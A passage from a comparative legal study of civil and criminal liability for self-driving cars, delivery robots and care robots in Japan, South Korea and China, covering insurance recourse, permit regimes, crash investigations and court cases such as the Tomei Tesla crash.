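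Vehicle-keeper liability in Japan also excludes property damage, so someone whose fence is knocked down by a robotaxi has to prove fault or a defect. Insurers have partly filled this gap with an add-on that pays victims even when the policyholder is not legally liable or when responsibility is unclear. Japan's general insurance association (日本損害保険協会, 2024) says the add-on is part of how its members are preparing to pay victims of Level 4 crashes quickly.

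### From the victim to the manufacturer

Suppose a Japanese robotaxi's software fails to recognise a pedestrian at night, the car kills the pedestrian, and the family's legal loss is 80 million yen. The money would move as follows:

1. The family claims against the taxi company as keeper, without having to prove that the software was defective.
2. The compulsory insurer pays 30 million yen, and the taxi company's voluntary insurer pays the other 50 million.
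3. The insurers take over the taxi company's right of recourse and claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act.
4. If they prove that the defect was the only cause, the manufacturer repays the full 80 million. If the taxi company was also careless, the manufacturer repays only its share.

Only the last two steps put the cost on the company that could have fixed the software. If the insurers pay the family and go no further, they bear the cost and eventually pass it on to everyone who pays premiums.

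The 2018 panel noted that insurers already found it hard in practice to recover money for defects in ordinary cars. A Japanese Digital Agency working group expected automated driving to make this harder, because an insurer may be unable to get the information that would show a defect and has no driver to interview (*AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ報告書*, 2024). Even with good data, a court may find that the system was not defective.

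Recourse also has to be worth the expense. If technical analysis costs 10 million yen and the insurer has a 30% chance of winning, a claim for 80 million is worth pursuing, but one for 4 million is not. An insurer with many claims about the same software could spread the cost of one analysis across them, if it recognised that they were related. *第5回事務局資料* (2024), a set of slides from デジタル庁 (the Digital Agency), points out that companies in the same corporate group can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance how to share losses.

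### Why Japan kept the keeper in front

The 2018 panel compared three ways of dealing with manufacturers, all of which would have kept the keeper liable.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Improve recourse | Insurers pay victims, then claim from manufacturers more easily | Recourse is difficult and needs better access to data |
| Share the premiums | Manufacturers and importers contribute to compulsory insurance in advance | A fair share is hard to calculate, and manufacturers would partly pay twice for insurance |
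| Create a new liability | Victims can also sue the manufacturer, which has to prove that its system had no defect | The burden could last indefinitely after the sale, and it is hard to justify for self-driving cars alone |

The panel preferred to improve recourse. It reasoned that owners and transport companies still control and benefit from automated cars, and that making them liable gets victims paid quickly. It also wanted one stable insurance scheme while cars from Level 0 to Level 4 shared the roads.

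Victims' need for quick payment is a strong reason for the keeper to remain liable, but a weaker reason to reject a new liability for manufacturers. Under that proposal, victims could still have claimed against the keeper, and it would have addressed the difficulty of proving a defect. The better objection is that a manufacturer might have to prove, many years after selling a car, that it had no defect, though legislators could set a time limit.

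The panel recommended a review in the early 2020s and said that a later review could consider making manufacturers pay first. The 2025 panel kept the existing approach because the technology had not changed enough to invalidate the earlier reasoning. For example, private Level 5 cars were not in use.

These conclusions interpret the 1955 Act and do not bind a court, although they come from the ministry that oversees the compulsory insurance scheme.

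### Japan's Level 4 permits and safety standards

According to City-Yuwa's *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025), a lack of technical standards had made automated driving equipment hard to install in cars, and Japan amended the Road Transport Vehicle Act in May 2019 to address this. The amendment took effect in 2020 and, together with changes to the Road Traffic Act, allowed Level 3 automated driving.

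A further amendment to the Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, created a permit for Level 4 operation without a driver. The transport ministry approves the driving system and sets the conditions in which it may run. The operator then gives the prefecture's public safety commission a plan covering the route and what to do after a crash. A supervisor must watch from the vehicle or a remote centre and end the operation if the monitoring equipment fails. The commission can suspend or revoke the permit. The first service began in May 2023 in the town of Eiheiji, where one person monitors three electric carts. The transport research institute JTTRI (2025) lists later services, including those in Matsuyama and Osaka.

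Holding the permit does not determine who compensates a victim. If a taxi company hires a technology firm that holds the permit, the taxi company is normally still the keeper. The permit conditions can still be useful evidence. A company that let its car run in heavy snow when the conditions prohibited this could hardly prove that it had taken proper care.

The safety standards are less precise. They require that an automated system not endanger other traffic, without specifying what a manufacturer must do to achieve this. The Digital Agency's working group proposed that a self-driving car should:

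- obey traffic law;
- cause no crash as long as other road users obey it too;
- avoid crashes as far as possible when others break it;
- reduce the harm when a crash is unavoidable.

The transport ministry's working group decided to put these principles into a guideline and to compare systems with a "competent and careful human driver" in specified risky situations. The guideline would be soft law, but it could considerably affect recourse. The Digital Agency's group expected courts to be less likely to find a defect in a system that had performed as the standards and guidelines required. If a court found no defect, the keeper would still have to compensate the victim, but the insurer probably could not recover the money.

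If the system did not meet the standards, an insurer suing for negligence would still have to prove that compliance would have prevented the crash. One suggestion in the working group was to reverse the burden of proof, so that the manufacturer would have to show that its car complied or that the crash would have happened anyway. This would be a fairly modest reform, since it would not help insurers against a manufacturer that could show compliance. But Japan would need legislation to adopt it, and the group did not recommend it.

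### Crash data and investigations in Japan

In April 2025, manufacturers and insurers were still building a system for sharing crash data from Level 3 cars. The 2025 panel called for a similar system for Level 4 cars, where insurers need it more because the car's data may be the only account of the crash.

Official investigations could also help. ITARDA, a traffic research foundation in Japan, has a committee that investigates self-driving car crashes, but people can refuse to cooperate with it. By May 2025 it had completed one investigation, in which it could not fully question some of the people involved. A working group at Japan's transport ministry proposed giving the task to a body with legal powers, such as the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates aviation, railway and shipping accidents. The board would examine crashes at Level 3 and above that caused, or could have caused,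 death or serious injury. It would investigate a Level 3 crash only if the system was still driving just before the crash. It would also investigate dangerous traffic violations, such as running a red light.

The working group wanted the investigations to be separate from any attempt to assign blame, so that people would speak more openly. This is a good way to prevent further crashes, but it may be less useful for recourse. An insurer could learn from a published report where to look for a defect, but the report might not include the raw data, and manufacturers might resist cooperating if every answer could cost them money. Since the same software may run in thousands of cars, preventing more crashes, the board's aim, should probably come first. Insurers would then need their own right to the data.

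As a simpler interim measure, the Digital Agency's group had suggested requiring companies to cooperate with investigations as a condition of approval for their driving systems.

In March 2026, the Japan Transport Safety Board still described its work as covering three modes of transport (運輸安全委員会, 2026). The government's newest policy document, *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* from July (デジタル社会推進会議, 2026), sets out policies for introducing new transport services but is not a statute.

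### South Korea's 2020 amendments

South Korea amended its compensation statute to cover recourse and crash investigation. Yoo reported in *Establishing Insurance System Including Mandatory Autonomous Vehicle Driving Information* that the amendment required self-driving cars to carry devices that record driving data and created a committee to investigate their crashes. Lee reported in *The Era of Autonomous Driving Intensifies... Insurance Systems Also Become More Concrete* that the changes were due to take effect in October 2020.

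The keeper still pays the victim first. Under article 29-2, an insurer that has paid for a crash caused by a defect in a self-driving car can recover the money from whoever is legally liable. The article mostly confirms a right insurers already had, and they still have to prove the defect.

South Korea's rules on data are more useful. The manufacturer must fit the recorder, and the car's owner must keep its records for a set period. The committee can obtain the recorder and require documents from the manufacturer. Victims, manufacturers and insurers that have paid can ask to see the records and the committee's findings. In Japan, by contrast, the ministry hoped in 2025 that insurers and manufacturers would agree on how to share Level 4 data.

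A recorder could also make the presumption of a defect in Korean product liability law easier to use. In the sudden-acceleration cases, families struggled to prove that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal. A record showing that the automated system was steering and controlling the speed would largely rule out pedal error. The insurer would still have to show that such a crash does not normally happen without a defect, which is difficult if a careful human driver might also have hit the pedestrian.

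For Level 4, South Korea has relied on special zones and certificates instead of a general permit like Japan's. The Autonomous Vehicle Act (Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport, 2024) provides for pilot zones with special rules for carrying paying passengers and freight. The March 2024 amendment added a performance certificate that allows manufacturers to sell Level 4 vehicles to certain businesses and public bodies before general safety standards exist. Park (2023), in *완전자율주행자동차의 운행 안전성 보장 제고 방안*, had looked to the German and Japanese traffic laws as models for a fuller system, including their rules on who supervises a driverless car.

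In August 2026, Koreans were still debating how to divide the final cost of a Level 4 crash, as Kim Jong-gap's proposal at the National Assembly seminar shows. The 2020 amendments let insurers seek reimbursement from the manufacturer, but do not set the shares that the operator, the software supplier and the remote assistant should pay.

### A missed software update

Suppose a manufacturer releases an update that helps its robotaxis recognise cyclists at night. The technology firm that runs the cars forgets to install it on one car, which later hits a cyclist. Under the Japanese ministry's interpretation, the taxi company must supervise the firm's updates and repairs. Because the firm was careless, the taxi company therefore cannot prove that it took proper care, and the cyclist can claim from the taxi company and its insurers.

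It is harder to determine who bears the final cost. If the original software was already unsafe when the car was delivered, the manufacturer may still be liable for a defect, though it will argue that the update would have prevented the crash. A court might then divide the loss between the manufacturer and the firm. If the update only added a newly built junction to the map, the original car was probably not defective, and the taxi company would have to seek reimbursement from the firm.

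If the manufacturer had never released an update for a known danger, the taxi company might be liable even if it had done everything right, because it could not prove that the car was free of defects. Its insurers would then have a much better claim against the manufacturer.

Korean courts could use the same reasoning, since their statute also requires the keeper to prove both care and the absence of a defect. An injured passenger would have an even easier claim, because the keeper could not avoid liability by proving care.

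Private owners are more likely than taxi companies to ignore an update. For recalls and changes in safety standards, the Digital Agency's group suggested letting manufacturers install updates without waiting for the owner, or designing cars so that automated driving is disabled until the update is installed. Disabling automated driving seems better than arguing later about whether an owner should have read a notification.

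### A hacked car with no careless keeper

The gap is bigger when a car is hacked. Suppose a Japanese taxi company has installed every security update, but a stranger still hacks into one of its robotaxis and uses it to kill a pedestrian. The 2018 panel compared this with a stolen car. The company has lost control of the car and no longer benefits from its use, so it is normally not liable as keeper, and its compulsory insurance does not pay.

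The family can instead turn to a government compensation scheme for victims of crashes involving hit-and-run drivers, uninsured cars or stolen cars. The scheme gets its money from a levy linked to compulsory insurance. If a defect in the driving system let the hacker in, the government can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

The scheme pays only up to the compulsory insurance limits. If the loss is again 80 million yen, the family can get at most 30 million from the government. To recover the other 50 million, the family has to either find a hacker who can pay or prove that the manufacturer is liable, unless the taxi company has bought the insurance add-on that pays even when the company is not legally liable.

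The family would be better off if the taxi company had been careless about security, because the company and its insurers would then owe the full 80 million yen. The panel compared poor security with leaving a car in the street with the key in the ignition, which can make the owner liable for what a thief does.

The comparison with theft works best when the hacker fully controls the car. If someone only sends false map data to the car and it drives into a crowd, the taxi company is still operating the car. The panel thought an automated car should be able to stay safe when outside data is wrong or communications fail, for example by stopping at the roadside. A car that cannot do this may have a defect, and the keeper would have to pay.

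South Korea has a similar government scheme for victims of unidentified and uninsured vehicles. A court could treat the hacker as an uninsured keeper and let the family claim from the scheme, but the compulsory limits would again leave a large loss uncovered. Either country could cover the rest by raising the limit for hacked cars and having manufacturers contribute to the cost. The Japanese panel objected to shared premiums because a fair contribution is hard to calculate, but that objection would be weaker here because their contributions would cover only one rare kind of crash.

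## What rules govern delivery robots and care robots?

South Korea and Japan have both let delivery robots use pavements since 2023, under much the same traffic rules as pedestrians. Korean operators need a safety certificate and insurance, while Japanese operators only have to notify the authorities. Neither country created a new liability rule for these robots, so a pedestrian hit by one usually has to prove carelessness or a defect, which is harder than claiming against the keeper of a car. China does not yet have national road rules for delivery robots. For care robots, the best evidence of how safe they should be is often a voluntary international standard that Japan helped to develop.

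### South Korea's certificate

Before November 2023, a Korean company could run a robot on a pavement only under a temporary exemption. A member of staff had to accompany the robot until the government dropped that condition in 2022, according to Lee's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations*. Smart City Korea's *Intelligent robot crime prevention and early morning delivery* (2023) lists the conditions for a later trial. The remote operator was the manager responsible for several robots, and the company had to buy insurance and stop the robot immediately after an accident.

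An amendment to South Korea's Intelligent Robots Act replaced the exemptions with a certificate. A robot may weigh up to 500 kg and be up to 80 cm wide, with a speed limit of 5 to 15 km/h depending on its weight (GCA Global, *The utilization of outdoor mobile robots for delivery, patrol, and other new*, 2023). It must pass all 16 tests, which include speed control, emergency stops, obstacle detection and crossing the road (Asia Economy, *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*).

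In South Korea, a certified robot has the status of a pedestrian, so it may use the pavement but may not jaywalk or cross on a red light (Daum's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*). The person running it must operate the controls accurately and avoid endangering others.

A certificate can also limit where a robot goes. In June 2026, Hyundai's MobED Pro, a 132.5-kg transport robot with a top speed of 10 km/h, received one that bars it from pedestrian crossings. *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) reports that Hyundai applied for certification without the crossing test. The robot's short-range radio link also keeps it within the operator's sight. If a company sent the robot across a road and it hit someone, the breach would be strong evidence of carelessness.

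Operators must have insurance, and the ministry appointed the Korean robot industry association to develop it, according to IoT World Today's *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea*. An earlier policy for the robot maker Neubility covered up to 180 million won for injuries and 1 billion won for property damage, Aju Daily reported in 2022. The injury cover was slightly more than the 150 million won that compulsory car insurance pays for a death. Liability insurance only ensures that the operator can pay what it owes, so an injured pedestrian still has to show that the operator is liable.

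### Japan's notification system

An amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act that took effect on 1 April 2023 introduced a category of "remotely operated small vehicles". According to METI's summary of the amendment, the limits on these vehicles are similar to those for electric wheelchairs.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 5–15 km/h, depending on weight | 6 km/h |
| Maximum width | 80 cm | 70 cm |
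| Before using the pavement | Obtain a safety certificate | Notify the prefecture's public safety commission |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Left to industry guidelines |

The speed difference matters because collision energy rises with the square of speed, so the same robot has nearly three times as much energy at 10 km/h as at 6 km/h.

A Japanese robot must also give way to pedestrians and have emergency stop buttons that people can reach from the front and back. The police may stop or move it, and the commission can suspend its use if the company breaks the rules.

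The company must notify the commission at least a week before the robot starts using a particular area, but this notification is not a safety approval. According to instructions issued by the Shimane Prefectural Police in 2024, officials ask for documents on the robot's structure and performance so that they know what will be on the road, not to check whether it is safe. The company can submit a certificate from the Robot Delivery Association, the industry body, but the police can also accept the manufacturer's specifications.

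This system is light because earlier trials had persuaded the police that a general ban was unnecessary. The Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) add that officers still need to know whom to contact, because the person controlling the robot is not beside it. The notification identifies a company that an injured pedestrian can sue, but it does not ensure that the company can pay.

### One supervisor and several robots

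Japanese law requires that a human be able to take control of a delivery robot. According to the Shimane instructions, the operator must be able to steer, reverse and change speed remotely, as well as stop the robot. The robot may avoid obstacles by itself, but one that drives entirely by program, with nobody able to take over, is outside the category these rules cover.

The remote operator must use the controls properly and keep the robot from endangering others, a duty equivalent to a driver's duty to drive safely. This duty applies to every robot the operator is supervising. The police therefore ask how many robots one person will control, what training that person gets, and how the company can later identify who was in control if several people share a robot.

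In May 2026, one operator could oversee at most four robots under the notification system, watching all of them on screens, according to the minutes of METI's council on delivery robots. When the operator took control of one robot, the others stopped. The association was considering whether the others could keep moving and whether constant watching was necessary.

Stopping isn't always safe. If two robots need help at once, one may have to wait in the middle of a road. The Shimane police list a robot getting stuck while crossing a wide road as a reason to issue orders to the company, and they consider whether better precautions would have prevented it. A court could reason similarly in a negligence claim. It might find that the company was careless to assign four robots to one supervisor, even if the supervisor did their best to handle two emergencies at once. If the supervisor was careless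 too, perhaps by watching a video, the company would normally pay as the employer.

### When the connection fails

Suppose a supervisor is watching four delivery robots and one loses its connection. It keeps moving for three metres and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a hip.

In Japan, a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot probably cannot bring a claim under vehicle-keeper liability. Transport ministry slides (2026) place remotely operated small vehicles, such as delivery robots, outside the Road Transport Vehicle Act, and the 1955 compensation Act takes its definition of a car from that statute. Compulsory car insurance would not apply either.

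The pedestrian therefore has to prove fault or a defect. The supervisor may have done nothing wrong, because nobody can steer a robot that has stopped receiving commands. The pedestrian has a stronger case against the company. The police ask how each robot behaves when its connection is slow or fails, so the company can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

Whether the company tested the route also matters. Toyota's engineers checked signal conditions before a trial in Okayama prefecture but found stretches with uneven reception once the robots were running, according to the METI council's minutes. A careful company would probably do a test run with the actual robot before starting a service. It should also stay within the manufacturer's limits. The Robot Delivery Association's *遠隔操作型小型車 RDA安全基準等策定状況* (2023) describes a safety standard that requires the manufacturer to specify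 how much communication delay the system can tolerate and how many robots one person may control.

If a bug prevented the robot from stopping by itself when it should have, the pedestrian can claim against the manufacturer for a defective product. If the fault lay in software that a separate company supplied as a service, the pedestrian would have to prove that company's negligence, according to a table of accident liabilities published by the transport ministry.

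The communication logs would help distinguish these explanations. The commission can demand them, along with records of the robot's movements and the operator's commands, but only to check compliance or decide whether to issue orders. The pedestrian would probably have to ask a court to order the company to produce them.

In South Korea, the pedestrian could also sue the operator for negligence, and the compulsory insurance would make damages easier to collect. A claim against the manufacturer could be stronger than in Japan because of the presumption of a defect. To invoke it, the pedestrian would try to prove that the robot was on a permitted route, that the manufacturer had designed its response to a lost connection, and that a certified robot does not normally run into someone when its signal fails. The emergency stop and obstacle detection tests would support the last point. The manufacturer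 might answer that the robot was not in normal use because the operator had ignored an update or taken it outside its certified area.

The dispute is simpler if the same company makes and operates the robot. Neubility runs delivery services with robots it makes, so it could not avoid liability by blaming a separate operator.

Both systems leave a gap when nobody was careless and the robot had no defect. For example, if a robot stops as designed when it loses its connection and a pedestrian walking behind trips over it, the pedestrian probably gets nothing, even in South Korea, where the operator is insured. Vehicle-keeper liability would make the claim much easier, because the operator would have to prove that the pedestrian or someone else was at fault.

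### Faster robots in Japan

In Japan, a pedestrian hit by a slightly faster robot could have a better claim. In trials reported to METI's council, Panasonic ran a robot at up to 9 km/h and the internet company Rakuten ran one at up to 8 km/h. Under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, officials classed Panasonic's robot as a motorised bicycle and Rakuten's as a light motor vehicle. Vehicle-keeper liability and compulsory insurance cover both types.

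Companies want even faster robots. Panasonic estimated that 20 km/h would roughly triple delivery efficiency, and Japan is now considering how to classify these robots. The consultancy PwC reported one proposal to the council, which would classify small, faster robots with mopeds or electric scooters and larger ones with "minicars". Kobayashi (2024), an Osaka lawyer, considered larger robots that could carry 180 to 200 kg at about 20 km/h, and pointed out that a change in the law could instead make them a type of remotely operated small vehicle.

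This choice could decide who pays for injuries. If lawmakers extended the present category without also changing the compensation rules, people hit by these larger robots could lose the protection of vehicle-keeper liability just as the machines became more dangerous. Parliament could avoid this by extending vehicle-keeper liability and compulsory insurance to all delivery robots. Premiums should be low for slow robots that rarely injure anyone.

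The industry still has little accident data on which to base those premiums. The Robot Delivery Association had certified nine companies by May 2026 and planned to have operators report accidents within 24 hours. According to the association's slides (2026), it would use the reports to revise its safety standards. That would help prevent accidents, but the association did not propose giving the reports to victims.

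### Delivery vehicles and humanoids in China

Under article 103 of China's draft traffic law, later rules would govern "functional unmanned vehicles", such as small driverless vehicles for deliveries and street cleaning. Some cities have already issued their own rules. Beijing's automated-driving demonstration zone issued trial rules for delivery vehicles in 2021 and manages these vehicles much like non-motor vehicles. Hangzhou's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since May 2024, covers functional unmanned vehicles and is binding within the city.

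The classification of delivery vehicles matters as much in China as it does in Japan. If a court treats one as a motor vehicle, article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law protects pedestrians. If the court treats it as a non-motor vehicle, a pedestrian normally has to prove fault or a defect. That burden would be hard to justify for the largest models. According to METI's council, for example, the Chinese company Neolix makes delivery vehicles in many sizes, including some that can carry a whole roll cage of goods.

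China has no special liability statute for humanoid robots. In July 2024, industry bodies in Shanghai published nonbinding governance guidelines that call for risk warnings, emergency procedures and user training. In early 2026, a standards committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards that includes safety and ethics. The SPC Opinions matter more to people injured by humanoids, because they direct courts to apply product liability to physical AI products.

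### Care robots and ISO 13482

The main safety standard for care robots, ISO 13482, was published in 2014. It covers robots that do tasks around the home, robots that carry people, and devices that physically assist a person, such as powered suits. It does not cover medical devices.

Japan played a large part in developing the international standard. NEDO, a government technology agency, funded a five-year project from 2009 in which researchers developed safety tests for these robots and contributed the results to that work. In February 2014 a Japanese body certified that Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair, met the new standard. Japan adopted a national version in 2016.

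The standard requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, including unstable movement, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. The manufacturer must then remove them through design where possible, add protective measures, and finally warn users about the hazards that remain. This order helps a claimant because a manufacturer that relied on a warning when a simple design change would have worked did not follow the standard.

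Suppose a lifting robot in a nursing home drops a resident because its camera mistakes a folded blanket for the resident's back. If the manufacturer never considered recognition errors, its departure from the standard would be evidence of both a defect and carelessness. The manufacturer would have a much better defence if it had fitted a second sensor to check the resident's weight and position, and tested it with ordinary bedding.

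A certificate would not decide the claim in either country, because testers examine a robot under chosen conditions and a nursing home will use it in many others. Korea's Product Liability Act protects a manufacturer if the defect resulted from complying with a standard set by law, but ISO 13482 is voluntary, and following it would rarely prevent a company from building a safer robot.

The nursing home may also be liable if it ignored the robot's weight limit or did not train its staff. In South Korea, the resident could lose the presumption of a defect because of such misuse. This seems harsh, since the resident had no control over how the staff used the robot, though the resident would still have a claim against the home. South Korea's compulsory robot insurance would not help, because it covers outdoor robots.

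### Liability in the robot strategies

Japan's government adopted an AI robotics strategy in 2026 to promote robots that can do several kinds of work. It covers 16 fields, including manufacturing, logistics and security. *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (Ishikawa, Hattori and Yamazaki, 2026) describes four issues that METI set for the strategy: supply chains, data and AI models, early markets, and research centres. METI was dealing with liability for injuries separately, in its guidance on civil liability.

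Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to evaluating the safety of AI robotics in July 2026. Either side in a lawsuit could cite it, like other soft law, as evidence of what reasonable care required.

South Korea's robot policy deals with liability more directly, but mainly through insurance. Article 19-2 of the Intelligent Robots Act provides for a scheme to cover damage caused by robots. According to the law firm Hwawoo (2024), the government's fourth basic plan for robots, from January 2024, focuses on competitiveness, wider use and a "robot-friendly" environment. The AI action plan of February 2026 does not change who pays for injuries.

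A Korean decision about training data could still affect liability. Asia Economy's *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage, Boosting Autonomous Driving Safety* reports that in May 2026 officials gave companies temporary permission to train delivery robots on unblurred street video. The clearer images should help robots recognise people. If a company with this permission kept using an older model that recognised people less well, an injured pedestrian could more easily prove that a safer design was available.

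## Who can be prosecuted when an autonomous machine kills or endangers someone?

Criminal courts in Japan, South Korea and China can punish people and, for some offences, companies, but not machines. In road cases so far, police and prosecutors have mostly pursued the person closest to the machine, such as a driver or an operator with a stop button. They can also pursue engineers and managers, but must prove what each one knew and could have done. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act lets prosecutors charge executives over deaths at work. It is unclear whether anyone has been charged over a 2023 case in which an industrial robot crushed a worker.

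### What criminal negligence requires

Criminal negligence is carelessness that the state punishes because it caused death or injury. A court generally has to find that the defendant could have foreseen the danger and avoided the harm but did not take the necessary care. The tests for civil negligence are similar, but a prosecutor has to meet a much higher standard of proof. Insurance can cover the damages a car keeper owes but not a prison sentence, which a court should not impose on a person who was not at fault.

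These requirements are easier to prove against a driver than against a developer. The driver had a duty to watch the road and the means to brake. Hundreds of engineers may have worked on the software years earlier, and each may have been careful enough even if the combined result was dangerous.

Japanese courts already held drivers using simpler automation to this duty. A judgment published by the Courts of Japan concerns a lorry driver who was using cruise control at about 80 km/h on an expressway in October 2016. Lost in thought, the driver let the lorry drift onto the hard shoulder, where it hit a broken-down coach, killing two of the coach's crew and injuring six passengers. The court sentenced the driver to two years' imprisonment.

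Level 2 systems also steer, which leaves the driver with little to do except watch, and people are bad at this. *「自動運転HMI委員会」 レベル2運転自動化システムの仮想事故に対する模擬裁判の実施報告* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) reports expert evidence that people miss more after about 30 minutes of monitoring. Drivers who see a system follow other cars reliably also tend to assume that it will detect any obstacle.

The group presented this evidence at a mock civil trial about an invented crash. The mock court still held the driver 60% responsible, and blamed the manufacturer and dealer only for explaining the system's limits poorly. A criminal court cannot divide guilt by percentage, though it can reduce the driver's sentence because others were also to blame.

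### Asleep in the passenger seat

In China's leading case on driver assistance, a court in Zhejiang province convicted a driver of dangerous driving in September 2025, although there had been no crash. The driver, surnamed Wang, drank alcohol, switched on his car's Level 2 system and used an illegally installed device that imitated hands on the steering wheel. He then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, where passers-by found him and alerted the police. According to Xinhua, the court gave him a fine of 4,000 yuan (about $580) and a month and a half of criminal detention.

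The Supreme People's Court published the case as Guiding Case 271 on 13 February 2026, in its first set of guiding cases on road traffic crime. The Court reasoned that driver assistance cannot replace the human driver, and that someone who switches it on is still performing the driving task and must keep the journey safe. People's Daily's *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例* (2026) adds that a person who uses an unauthorised accessory to evade the system's monitoring remains the driver even when not in the driver's seat.

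Lower courts are to refer to a guiding case when deciding similar cases, although it is not a statute (SpaceDaily, *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*, 2026). A common rule is useful because Chinese courts handled more than 230,000 first-instance dangerous driving cases in 2025 (Cao, *China sees drop in traffic cases in 2025, clarifies driver liability*, 2026).

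Drunk driving is an intentional offence in China and does not require an accident. Wang's case therefore settled who was driving, but not what a careful driver should have foreseen. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that another drunk driver, Duan, slept while his car travelled more than 100 kilometres. The car then stopped in a motorway lane, causing a collision that injured several people. The court gave Duan the same detention and fine as Wang and also ordered him to pay compensation.

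If someone dies, prosecutors may bring the more serious charge of causing a traffic accident, which requires them to prove causation. Under Guiding Case 269, from the same set, judges should not treat the police's finding of responsibility as proof of criminal responsibility. The police had blamed a driver who fled the scene, but the court acquitted him because his fleeing afterwards had not caused the crash. A driver whose assistance system failed could use the same rule to ask the court to examine the failure, though a driver who was asleep would probably still have contributed to the crash.

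### What the guiding case leaves open

Caixin summarises the ruling as keeping humans primarily responsible "until full autonomy is achieved". This summary goes further than the published rule, which covers only driver assistance. In December 2025, the industry ministry permitted two Level 3 models to begin trial operations. While a Level 3 system is driving within its set conditions, the human is no longer performing the driving task, so the reasoning in Wang's case does not directly apply.

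It could apply again once the system asks the human to take over. If a drunk person sleeps through that request and the car hits a cyclist, prosecutors could argue that someone who has to be ready to drive must stay sober. The defence could answer that the system was driving when the danger arose and left too little time to respond. The guiding case does not settle this dispute. At Level 4, there may be no driver to charge.

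The legal scholar Pi Yong argues in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* that existing Chinese offences hardly fit crashes while a car is driving itself. In Pi's view, a person in the driver's seat who fails to take over, or takes over too late to change the outcome, does not commit the traffic accident offence unless a statute specifically says so. Pi would instead make manufacturers responsible for managing safety throughout a car's production and use, and punish those that refuse in serious cases.

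This proposal would punish someone in the company for a choice they made, such as refusing to fix a known danger, but would not punish anyone for a death that careful management could not have prevented. The victim's family may find that hard to accept, but the alternative is to punish a person for being in the driver's seat. China's draft traffic law does not go as far as Pi proposes, because the traffic violations that manufacturers would answer for are not crimes by themselves.

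### The Tomei crash

A Japanese court had to decide whether the failure of a driver-assistance system excuses a sleeping driver. On 29 April 2018, a van stopped for a traffic jam on the Tomei Expressway, and a motorcyclist ran into it and fell. A friend who was riding alongside stopped to help. Minutes later, a Tesla Model X with its Level 2 system on hit the friend's parked motorcycle, then ran over and killed the friend. Two other people were injured.

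The Tesla's driver admitted falling asleep but denied the crime. The defence argued that a malfunction was the decisive cause, because the car had driven safely for about five minutes without the driver's attention before it suddenly failed to detect the vehicles ahead and accelerated.

On 31 March 2020, the Yokohama District Court convicted the driver of negligent driving causing death and injury and imposed a sentence of three years' imprisonment, suspended for five years. The judgment is final. According to Imai (2021), in *自動運転車による事故と刑事責任*, the court reasoned that the driver had a duty to stop driving at about 2.44 pm, after becoming too sleepy to watch the road. It found the danger foreseeable because the manual required constant attention and the driver knew that the system had limits.

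The court accepted that a crash was not likely at that moment and that the system later did something its designers had not intended. But drivers have a duty to stay alert partly because such a system may fail, so its failure did not break the causal link between the driver's sleep and the death.

The court also found that an alert driver could have avoided the collision. The Tesla was moving at about 13 km/h when it was 46 metres from the motorcycle, and it kept accelerating until it was about 19 metres away. The court thought a driver could still have braked in time at that point. The finding seems right, because a driver who was watching would have seen the stopped vehicles earlier. A driver surprised by the acceleration would have had little time to react, since at its highest recorded speed of 38 km/h the car would have covered those 19 metres in less than two seconds.

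Imai objects that the court should have compared how probable each cause was. One illustration has three possible causes: the driver's failure to stop when slightly drowsy, the failure to stop when very drowsy, and the system's faulty processing. Imai assumes that all three are equally likely to occur and that they would lead to the death with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Dividing each probability by their total of 1.8 gives 28%, 33% and 39%, which makes the system's faulty processing the most likely cause.

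Imai chose these numbers for illustration, and they are not evidence of what happened on the Tomei Expressway. The method also treats the causes as alternatives, although the death may have required both an accelerating car and a driver who did not brake. A court can convict one person without ruling out other contributing causes.

Imai's criticism is more persuasive as a complaint about what the trial failed to investigate. According to Kitazaki and colleagues, the court left open whether the system had malfunctioned or reached its limits. The court could convict the driver without knowing which, but engineers would need to know to prevent another crash. The family's later lawsuit against Tesla in California did not settle the question either, because the California court dismissed it on the ground that Japan was the better place to hear it.

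### The e-Palette collision

The police also focused on the human operator after a collision at the Paralympic village in Tokyo on 26 August 2021. An e-Palette, a small electric bus made by Toyota, was running at Level 2 with a Toyota employee on board when it hit a visually impaired judo athlete on a pedestrian crossing and slightly injured his leg. Toyota (2021) apologised the next day and suspended the service.

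On 6 January 2022, the police referred the employee to prosecutors on suspicion of negligent driving causing injury. Jiji Press (2022) reported in *選手村事故、書類送検* that he admitted the allegation and that the police found no problem with the vehicle. It is unclear whether the prosecutors then charged him.

The official investigation was not meant to assign blame, and it found several causes. The Automated Vehicle Accident Investigation Committee (2023), in *自動運転車事故調査報告書*, reported that:

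- the employee slowed the bus about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds too late, after allowing for a normal reaction time;
- a traffic guard signalled to pedestrians to stop but did not call out to the athlete;
- the guard's employer believed that buses had priority, while Toyota and the organisers believed that pedestrians did;
- Toyota had asked for traffic lights, but the organisers decided to use guards;
- once the employee restarted the bus, its system stopped checking the pavement beside the crossing, as its designers intended.

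The employee could start and slow the bus but not steer it. He was still legally the driver, so the police had a reason to investigate him. Even if a court had convicted him, the next operator could have faced the same crossing, guard and misunderstanding about priority.

### When prosecutors can reach a manufacturer

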